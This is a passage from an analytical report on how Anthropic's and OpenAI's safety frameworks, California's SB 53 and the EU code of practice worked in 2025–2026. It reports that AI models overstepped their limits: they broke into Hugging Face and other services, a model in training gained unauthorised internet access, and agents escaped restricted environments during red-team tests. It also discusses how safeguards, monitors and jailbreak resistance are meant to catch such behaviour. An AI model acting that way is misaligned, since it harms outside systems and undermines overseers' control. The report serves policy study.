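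He also thinks writing the public report on the safeguards had a lasting effect. When someone proposes to loosen a filter or exempt a customer, colleagues often point out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update.

Karnofsky's account of security is less favourable. The policy led Anthropic to expand its security work, but also to concentrate on a few measures, especially the limits on outgoing data. He worries that less glamorous security work suffered as a result. Staff disagreed about whether the ASL-3 standard required protection against skilled employees with authorised access to the weights. Karnofsky believes that if it did not, Anthropic would probably have met the standard without the limits on outgoing data. He is also unsure whether making the models resistant to jailbreaks on this one subject was worth the effort.

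Karnofsky has an interest in the answer because he helped to invent these policies, but he admits enough drawbacks to make his account credible. His explanation of why the policy worked is less convincing. He attributes most of its effect to a publicly declared goal that the leadership supported, and little to the threat of a pause. That explanation favors the new policy, which kept public goals and dropped the threat. Anthropic had both in 2025, so its experience with ASL-3 cannot show which was responsible.

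OpenAI's first High rating for biology followed a similar course. In June 2025, as its models approached the threshold, the company said it was strengthening safeguards, expanding its tests and adding security controls. In July it applied the rating to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misuse before a model with that rating could be released.

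OpenAI then prepared for High capability in cybersecurity before it had a model at that level. It announced in *Strengthening cyber resilience* that it was planning as though each new model could reach the threshold, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as having reached it. Nobody has shown that any of these launches slipped because a safeguard was late. They are evidence that thresholds can make companies prepare, but they do not show what a company would do if it were unprepared on launch day.

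### Mythos Preview: a limit the policy did not require

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic judged this danger separately from its responsible scaling policy, which did not require the restriction. It had removed the policy's references to cyber operations in February, and the version in force in April had no threshold that a model could reach through hacking ability.

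Holding back Mythos may also have been the most expensive restraint so far. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post that is very critical of Anthropic, Dario Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Outsiders cannot check how large the lead was. Anthropic could also keep using the model internally, so it lost sales and publicity, but the delay did not necessarily slow its research.

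The case weakens the argument that companies restrain themselves only when they have bound themselves in advance. It also shows how incomplete a framework can be. Anthropic removed hacking ability from its policy, and less than two months later decided it was dangerous enough to delay its best model by months.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded from new test results that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, it confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold. In tests by experts, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into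 working attacks.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release in the meantime. It trained the model to refuse more requests for help with attacks. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of attempts to get around the safeguards, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added monitoring that can stop the model if it appears to act without authorisation. The company limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first, and planned to extend them to people who defend computer systems.

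The safeguards also affected ordinary users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that they might mistake legitimate work for misuse, even work unrelated to security. In ChatGPT, users may have to review an action before the model continues. For companies that use the model through their own software, the task stops instead.

The restriction on release was short. AFP reported that OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September, less than a month after the first warning. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised cybersecurity model, on 5 November.

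OpenAI's framework required more at Critical than a careful release. The table sets its main requirements beside what the company did.

| The framework at the Critical level | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard | It paused work that did not meet its new requirements and continued work that did |
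| Have safeguards during development that sufficiently minimize the risk | It isolated Astra more strictly, monitored all its work with tools, and held back the largest training run until 28 August |
| Have such safeguards before release | On 1 September it judged that Astra's safeguards were sufficient |
| Publish the scope of testing, the results and information about the safeguards | It published a summary on 1 September and promised more in the system card |
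| Update the framework before any model reaches Critical (an expectation, not a promise) | It did not do so in time |

Whether OpenAI complied with the requirement to halt depends on when it took effect. The framework calls for extra safeguards as soon as OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach Critical, but it ties the halt to the model reaching that threshold. If OpenAI had to halt only once it had confirmed the rating on 1 September, it had probably specified the controls by then. If the warning of 7 August was enough to trigger the halt, all development of Astra should have stopped until a Critical standard existed.

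By 18 August, OpenAI had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements, and some of Astra's training and evaluation already met them. A significant number of other projects were still waiting. OpenAI may have written an adequate standard before it allowed any of this work to continue, but outsiders have neither the text nor its date, so they cannot tell whether the company halted development as it had promised or only slowed it.

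Either way, OpenAI wrote the standard itself, though it does not appear to have been trivial to meet, since the company says doing so came at great cost and delayed its research.

### The pauses of July and August 2026

In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and four other services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Astra was not involved. One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI (2026) says it has since deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it.

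Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more limited way to execute code fairly quickly, then checked project by project which work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it tested its defences and extended its monitoring.

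OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, meant for future versions of Astra, and restarted it on 28 August after introducing new safety and security requirements. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

The company has explained the two-week pause in slightly different ways. On 18 August, it cited both the breach and the early evidence about Astra. Two weeks later, it wrote that, after the breach, it had paused to strengthen its training systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company also stressed that the new measures were part of a general tightening as models became more capable, not simply a reaction to the breach.

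OpenAI stopped its models from using tools in July, before it had the test results that raised concern about Astra, so the threshold cannot explain that step. Those results led directly to the restrictions on Astra from 7 August. OpenAI has not published exact dates for the two-week pause, but it later linked the pause to the incident.

OpenAI also says later tests showed that the safeguards it used for released models at the time would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. If so, the company had effective protections but wasn't using them where the danger arose. The claim supports the view that frameworks made companies build useful safeguards, but it also shows that safeguards achieve little if the policy doesn't require them where they are needed.

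OpenAI later tested whether Astra would behave differently by giving the models the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the July incident, in a simulation with tempting targets nearby. Sol tried to reach those targets in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra in none. This supports the decision to continue with Astra, but OpenAI designed the test in response to one incident, and a model that passes it may still fail a test with a different kind of temptation.

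Anthropic also paused some work because it had discovered break-ins by its own models, not because of a rule in its policy. On 31 August, it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's next pause was shorter but broader. On 20 September, a model in training gained limited internet access, which the company had meant to prevent. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and work with tools for its most capable models.

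OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, but The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) and articles in other newspapers reported this only on 24 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, some succeeded, and the company fixed the weaknesses they had found before resuming training. It did not find an easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

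The framework gives little guidance for such a case. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that a safeguard is not working as expected, it must check that evidence and review whether its safeguards are sufficient. Critical models also need sufficient safeguards during development, so OpenAI arguably had to stop until it had repaired them. But the framework does not specify how long a company may continue while it investigates. OpenAI stopped before investigating, which is stricter than the explicit rule.

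The two-week pause and the September pause together took up 25 of the 72 days between 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed the first breach, and 1 October. They covered different work, so OpenAI did not halt all its work for a third of that time. But they were substantial interruptions in an industry where companies release new models every few weeks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's September pause.

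OpenAI has since made such pauses easier to carry out. In November it introduced Control Room, which can halt a research project's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT Home's report on OpenAI's policy statement of 18 November. Research teams do not have to build their own way to switch a model off. OpenAI has also continued to review what its models did before the pauses, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

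OpenAI also decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the company was shelving the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In its policy statement of 18 November, OpenAI presents both this decision and its pause in training as steps to meet its safety standards.

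This case comes closest to a company holding back a finished model because its safeguards were inadequate. The framework requires OpenAI to protect against a misaligned model as well as malicious users, and a highly capable model that exceeds its authority could fail that requirement. But "safety standards" may also refer to the stricter rules that OpenAI adopted after July. Models had also just exceeded their limits in two serious incidents at the company, so OpenAI might have withheld this one even without a framework.

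### A delay without an incident

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and needed time to protect the model's weights better. He writes that no incident, or credible concern about one, caused the delay.

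Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from improving model capabilities to work such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Its existing models remained available. Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic's policy did not require the delay. The company had already mentioned the delay in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October, about two weeks before it declared the threshold for automated AI research met. The policy still requires a delay on only two grounds, a clear lead or competitors' safeguards, and Anthropic has not justified this delay by either.

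In February, Anthropic abandoned a promise to wait for stronger protection of the weights once its models could automate research. Nine months later, it chose to wait for better protection anyway. But it now decides how much protection is enough and how long to wait, whereas the old policy was meant to set both in advance.

The Tech Trenches post argues that outsiders cannot verify any of this, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and nobody will see training begin in January. It accepts that the company postponed something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic told investors it was delaying by more than a month to prevent theft, and presented the delay to the public as leadership on safety only after the listing. The post also points out that Anthropic's products kept arriving on schedule, including two new models on 9 November,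 although the company was holding back the general release of some newer models until its classifiers improved.

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement, which gives a rough idea of the commercial cost. Index funds had to buy the stock that day for an unrelated reason, so the rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay. But they evidently did not regard six weeks as a disaster. This matters because companies have often justified weaker promises by citing the commercial damage a pause would do.

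### Did the frameworks prepare companies to stop?

The companies may have been able to stop in 2026 because their frameworks had prepared them. OpenAI had defined a Critical level long before it had a model that might reach it. It also had tests to detect such a model and a group of senior staff to judge the results. OpenAI restricted work on Astra within a day of getting the model's results. Without a written threshold, its staff would first have had to agree on whether there was a problem.

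The more sceptical reading is that the companies stopped because harm had already occurred and they were under public scrutiny. OpenAI first paused after its models had broken into five services, and Anthropic paused its riskier training after finding that its own models had done something similar. On this view, a framework might help a company explain a pause, but the company pauses because of embarrassment, legal danger and fear of another incident.

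August 2026 is a poor test of what makes companies pause, because the breach and the evidence about Astra came within about three weeks of each other and either could have caused a pause. In 2025, thresholds alone led to new safeguards but no known stoppage. In September 2026, an incident alone stopped nearly all work on OpenAI's best models. The frameworks therefore seem to have prepared companies much better to release models safely than to stop, and they barely covered the research environments where the incidents happened.

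Anthropic's restraint with Mythos and its delay of the next model do not fit the sceptical reading very well, since the company does not attribute them to an incident. But they don't support the frameworks much either, because the policy did not require them. They suggest that the leaders' own judgement can produce restraint. Years of work on the policy may have partly shaped that judgement, or Anthropic may have adopted the policy because its leaders already thought this way.

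Karnofsky wrote in February that he did not believe any leading company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy of this kind. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic had each done so on their own for weeks at a time, but it is doubtful that either acted mainly because of its policy, so he may still be right about the cause. The events are clearer evidence against the idea that competition prevents a company from stopping alone. RBC-Ukraine reports that OpenAI now cites the September pause as an example of putting safety first despite the competitive disadvantage.

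Internal records could partly answer the question. The framework made a difference if OpenAI's advisory group recommended holding back the large training run because of the Critical threshold, and the leadership agreed before discussing the breach. It probably made no difference if the group wrote its justification after the leadership had decided to stop. The outside evaluators who now work with both companies might be able to examine such records, but their agreements may not let them publish what they find.

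A comparison with a developer that has no framework would also help. If that developer stopped just as quickly after a similar incident, the sceptics would have a stronger case. The best evidence for frameworks would be a pause that began when a model crossed a threshold, before anything had gone wrong, and ended only when the company met a standard it had published beforehand.

Anthropic's delay could provide weaker evidence soon. If the company postpones training again in January because its security is still inadequate, then training does depend on meeting the higher standard. If training begins on time, outsiders will need to know what the standard was and whether Anthropic met it, because a company that had just chosen a convenient date would also begin on time.

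## What did California's SB 53 make binding?

SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and be honest about whether they are following it. The law doesn't require any specific safeguard and never requires a pause. A company may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and gives a reason. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

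### Which companies and dangers the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. For example, the law applies to a company that uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and another 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, because the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶.

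Every such company must publish basic information about each new model, report serious incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also have a safety framework. The fines also apply only to large developers, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A start-up that trained a very large model would have some duties but face no fine for ignoring them.

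The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This threshold is far below the thousands of deaths that Anthropic and OpenAI used in their own policies. But the incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A cyberattack that did billions of dollars of damage would not count if human hackers closely directed the model, unless the model had also escaped control.

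The definition is stricter about marginal risk. A company may disregard information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, unless the other source is also an AI model of this type. It cannot argue that its model's advice on weapons is harmless because a competitor's chatbot gives the same advice. Meta's 2025 framework left more room for that argument. However, the definition determines only which risks a framework must address, and the company still chooses the thresholds.

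### What companies have to publish and report

A framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects. Several follow the if-then structure of the original policies: how the company defines and tests for dangerous capabilities, what measures it takes in response, and how it reviews those measures before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. The company must also describe its use of outside assessors, security for unreleased weights, response to incidents, internal governance, and handling of the risk that a model in internal use will get around oversight. Finally, it must describe how it takes account of standards and best practice, and when it updates the framework.

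The law sets no minimum for any of these. A company can comply whether it has outsiders assess one model a year or every model, as long as it describes its practice and then follows it.

The rules on model releases are more definite. By the day it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can do this in a system card. If this rule had applied in 2025, and if the models were above the computing threshold, xAI could not lawfully have released Grok 4 without a safety report. Google would have had trouble justifying the weeks between the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro and its model card, since the law's exemption for models shared mainly for evaluation would hardly have covered that release.

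Companies also have to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months unless they tell the office in writing that they will follow another reasonable schedule. The public doesn't see these summaries. Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the full text for five years.

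A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of the weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts once the risk has materialised. The only category that requires no physical harm or large loss is deception by a model. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

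Breaking into another company's systems is not enough to require a report. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 apparently injured nobody, so OpenAI probably had to report it only if its agents had deceived OpenAI itself in the way the law describes. Outsiders cannot find out from the state whether OpenAI filed a report, because these reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office must produce yearly summaries from 1 January 2027, but these will be anonymous and combine all the incidents it has reviewed.

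### How much of METR's proposal became law

METR wanted every responsible scaling policy to cover limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. The table sets these against the law.

| METR's component | What SB 53 makes a duty | What a company only has to describe | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Publish a framework that covers thresholds | Where its thresholds lie and how it assesses them | Thresholds set by the state |
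| Protections | Apply whatever safeguards the framework promises | Its safeguards and its security for unreleased weights | Any required safeguard or level of security |
| Evaluation | Publish summaries of risk assessments with new models; send the state summaries on internal use | How it tests and how it uses outside assessors | Any required test |
| Response | Report critical incidents; keep any promise to pause that the framework contains | How it decides on release and responds to incidents | A duty to pause; a power for the state to stop a model |
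| Accountability | Follow the framework; publish and justify changes; make no misleading statements; protect whistleblowers | Its internal governance | Regular outside audits; outside approval of changes |

SB 53 made accountability binding to a much greater extent than the other parts of responsible scaling policies. It gives the least support to the promise to stop. The legislature wrote that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but it put this in the law's opening findings, which create no duty.

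The whistleblower rules may be the most useful part of the law for checking the companies' claims. If an employee responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 and tells the attorney general, the company may not retaliate. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates on the investigation to the employee who made the report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

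### A company may weaken its framework and follow the weaker one

Suppose a company promises in its framework not to release a model with a certain hacking ability until outside testers have failed to get around the model's safeguards. The company trains such a model, and the testers get around the safeguards. Releasing the model anyway would break the law. But the company could lawfully release it with the same weaknesses if it first changed the promise to let its own staff decide whether the safeguards were sufficient, and they decided that they were.

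A company that modifies its framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. The state does not have to approve the change or find the justification convincing. The law also doesn't explicitly require publication before the change takes effect. A company might therefore adopt a weaker rule, release a model under it, and publish the new text a few weeks later. The attorney general could answer that a company has to comply with the version it has published, and the wording allows either reading.

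The ban on false statements limits this freedom somewhat. A company may cite a competitor's release of a similar model as its reason for weakening a safeguard, but it may not claim that new tests showed a lower risk if its staff know they did not. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption would probably protect honest mistakes, perhaps including Anthropic's failure to consider the contractor platforms in its February 2026 Risk Report.

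In December 2025, when Anthropic announced its plans for SB 53, it wrote that the law ensures safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". Two months later, soon after the law took effect, the company publicly dropped its promise to pause and published a long explanation. Even if SB 53 had applied to that promise, Anthropic would already have done most of what the law requires of a company that changes its commitments.

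The penalties are also small for companies of this size. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, depending on its severity, which is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that needs a framework. A court might count several violations, and a public finding that a company had lied about safety could do more damage than the fine. But a company that can't keep a commitment still loses less by revising its framework before violating it.

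SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever their own policies said. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024 and convened a group of experts, whose recommendations led to SB 53. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to objections from the technology industry and notes that the new law omits SB 1047's section on outside audits. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* also lists a "kill switch" among the dropped requirements. SB 53 itself became narrower as it moved through the legislature. According to the Future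 of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, earlier drafts let the attorney general revise the law's main definitions by regulation, while the final version has the Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature.

### Why Anthropic has a separate framework for the law

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, before any other major developer had set out its plans for SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic uses the framework to comply with SB 53 and other regulations. It calls the RSP its "voluntary safety policy", which reflects what it thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond or differs from the law.

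Keeping the voluntary policy separate from the compliance framework lets a company be more ambitious in the policy and experiment with rules that may turn out badly. But it also means California does not enforce most of the promises people argued about for years. When the law took effect, Anthropic's RSP still contained the promise to pause. Breaking that promise would probably not have violated SB 53 unless the compliance framework also contained it.

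Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons, which its RSP no longer covers. The framework is therefore the better starting point for finding out what Anthropic has promised about hacking.

The RSP may still have some legal force. SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them. If Anthropic claimed to follow its RSP while knowingly ignoring it, it could break the law even though the RSP is voluntary. The law also defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, which the RSP contains. The attorney general could argue that the law therefore covers the RSP, even if Anthropic calls it voluntary. A court might disagree, since Anthropic has clearly designated another document as its framework.

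OpenAI made a similar separation in May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework. Three months earlier, critics had accused the company of breaking SB 53 by violating its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had other reasons to write a legal document, and there is no evidence that the accusation prompted it. But anyone who makes such a complaint now must first show that the broken promise is in the Frontier Governance Framework.

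### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released it without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) described the case as a possible first test of the law.

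The dispute is about safeguards against misalignment, meaning protections in case the model itself deceives its developer, sabotages research or tries to escape. In its framework's table of thresholds, OpenAI requires these safeguards "for large-scale internal deployment" of a model that is High in cybersecurity. The table attaches no further condition to this requirement.

OpenAI says it meant to include such a condition. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it calls its wording "ambiguous" and says the safeguards are necessary only when a model combines High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, and it promised to make the condition explicit in future versions.

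The framework gives this reading some support. The words "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appear in the same row of the table, but in the column describing the risk, where OpenAI explains how a model might get past its technical controls. The column listing the required safeguards doesn't repeat those words. A separate table on autonomy calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High in any tracked category. One could read this as applying to every High model, or only to those that also have long-range autonomy.

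Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the text was unambiguous. The wording favors his reading, because someone who looked up the requirements for a High model would find an unconditional one. OpenAI's explanation of the requirement's purpose is plausible, but the company published it with the model rather than correcting the framework beforehand.

It is also uncertain whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests for this and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks, and on its experts' judgement. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led the world on measures of autonomous work. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule this out, but it was less cautious about autonomy, which it treated the model as lacking because it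 had no evidence of it.

If the requirement did apply, OpenAI probably did not meet it. OpenAI monitored all internal use of its coding models through standard tools, but reviewed the activity only afterwards. It conceded in the system card that this could not prevent harm as an adequate safeguards report would require. OpenAI told Nolan that it had completed its full testing and governance process and was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

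The law's exception for honest and reasonable statements applies to its ban on misleading statements, so it would not excuse OpenAI for failing to follow its framework. A court could still take an honest misreading into account when it sets the fine. A company that writes an unclear promise therefore runs some risk that a judge will read it strictly.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own plan and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and doesn't lie about it.

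### Has California enforced the law?

California does not appear to have fined or sued any company under SB 53 by December 2026. A fine would be hard to keep secret because it requires a lawsuit, which only the attorney general can bring. In February, the attorney general's office told Nolan that it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation of OpenAI. The office may have investigated and found no violation, or it may still be investigating.

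Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*, which draws on a Reuters interview, reports that California Attorney General Rob Bonta was strengthening his office's expertise through a programme on AI oversight and accountability. The office also told OpenAI that it was still watching how the company keeps its products safe. After the Hugging Face breach, 15 states jointly demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The demand put pressure on the company but was not a penalty under California's law.

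Anthropic's missing biological filters might be a clearer test of SB 53 than the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The failure continued until April 2026, about three months after the law took effect, and Anthropic has admitted the facts. Whether the failure broke the law depends on what the compliance framework promised about contractors. The episode also shows how much enforcement relies on companies reporting their own failures, since the state had no inspection that would have found this one.

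ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) mainly objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom as saying the law "does a little, not enough".

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), written by Ziosi and twelve others for the Carnegie Endowment, is more favourable. It accepts that companies should design their own practices, because they have much of the expertise, and treats the law as a way to collect evidence for later rules. But it says that California still has to get better at evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Some contributors have since moved to the institutions concerned, with one writer now at the Office of Emergency Services, another at Anthropic, and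 an adviser at OpenAI.

Both assessments accept that the state cannot yet check most of what the companies claim. They differ on whether a law with that weakness is a useful first step or a poor model for the rest of the country.

### Could the federal government override it?

SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 discouraged states from regulating AI and sought a uniform national policy. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Overriding one would normally take an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation, or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

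Federal preemption is a real threat, however. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government has opposed state rules for frontier AI, while several states have moved towards requiring published safety frameworks. Wiener told a conference in February 2026 that it was absurd for Washington to do nothing about AI and also tell the states to do nothing. He thought SB 53 would make a good national standard, which ARI opposes. A federal law that copied SB 53 and overrode the states would keep its duties but prevent California from adding stronger ones.

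SB 53 survived its first year, but its future depends partly on federal decisions. Anthropic wants Congress to leave state laws in place unless it enacts a rigorous federal system at least as strong as the strongest measures in the company's own proposal. In November 2026, Ziosi's report still treated SB 53 as a law that California was implementing, and predicted that its results would inform federal policy.

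### What New York and Illinois add

New York and Illinois have passed laws with the same basic structure as SB 53. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers have to register from November 2026, according to WXXI News, whereas SB 53 leaves each company to work out whether it is covered.

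More importantly, Illinois's SB 315 adds a yearly independent audit from 2028. An auditor could discover a lapse without waiting for the company to notice or an employee to complain. An audit against the company's own framework would still let the company decide what the framework requires, but would make it harder for the company to break its commitments.

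## What did the EU code of practice make binding?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the code of practice describes one way of doing so. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree not to develop, release or use a model whose risks are unacceptable, even if their competitors are less careful. But each company sets its own definition of acceptable risk, and by early December 2026 the European Commission had not publicly overruled any of these definitions.

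### From the AI Act to the code

The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose AI apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes specifically from capabilities at or beyond the level of the most advanced models, significantly affects the EU market, and can spread widely through products built on a model. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), developers must notify the Commission of such models, evaluate them, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

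Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, published on 10 July 2025, to turn these general duties into specific steps. Signing it is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove their compliance in other ways. But under the code's terms, following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act, so the Commission could still find that a company had broken the law even if it took every step.

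A signatory can also break the code without breaking the Act if it has dealt with the risk in some other way. But it would have trouble arguing this if it had been citing the code as its proof of compliance.

The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (dpa, 2026, *KI-Angriffe*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, far more than SB 53 allows for a single violation.

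### One model under the safety chapter

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments in its chapter on safety and security. Suppose a signatory plans a 30 June 2027 release for a model that may be unusually good at hacking. The company, dates and risk tiers in this example are invented, but the steps follow the chapter.

The company must approve a safety framework at least two weeks before the release, which means by 16 June. Within five business days of approving it, the company must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The framework must divide each main risk into measurable tiers based on what models can do. This company has three tiers for hacking. A tier 1 model makes professional hackers faster, a tier 2 model lets a novice carry out known kinds of attack,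 and a tier 3 model finds and exploits unknown flaws in well-protected systems without help.

The company's existing models are at tier 1. It must outline in advance which safeguards each tier requires and estimate when it will have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached. Anthropic had withdrawn a similar promise about ASL-4 before the code appeared.

Every signatory to the EU code of practice must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the code, but neither company's voluntary policy covers all four. The requirement probably helps explain why the separate frameworks they wrote for legal purposes cover more.

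During training, the company runs quick tests at points chosen in advance, for example after a certain amount of computing. Before release, it must do a full assessment using methods that are at least state of the art. Its testers have to get as much out of the model as the relevant attackers could, perhaps by retraining it or connecting it to hacking tools. The tests that Anthropic ran in 2024 without basic techniques would probably have fallen short of this standard. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so testing should start by 2 June.

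Qualified outside evaluators must test the model too, unless it is no riskier than a model the company has already shown to be safe. The company may go ahead without them if it searched early and found nobody suitable, but it must then treat the lack of outside testing as an extra source of uncertainty. After release, the company must give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

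Suppose the tests put the model at tier 2 but close to tier 3. The company has to estimate how likely and how severe the harm could be, but it need not use numbers. One of the chapter's examples of an adequate estimate combines "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high". Companies can therefore still use "unlikely", which Campos criticised as too vague in 2023.

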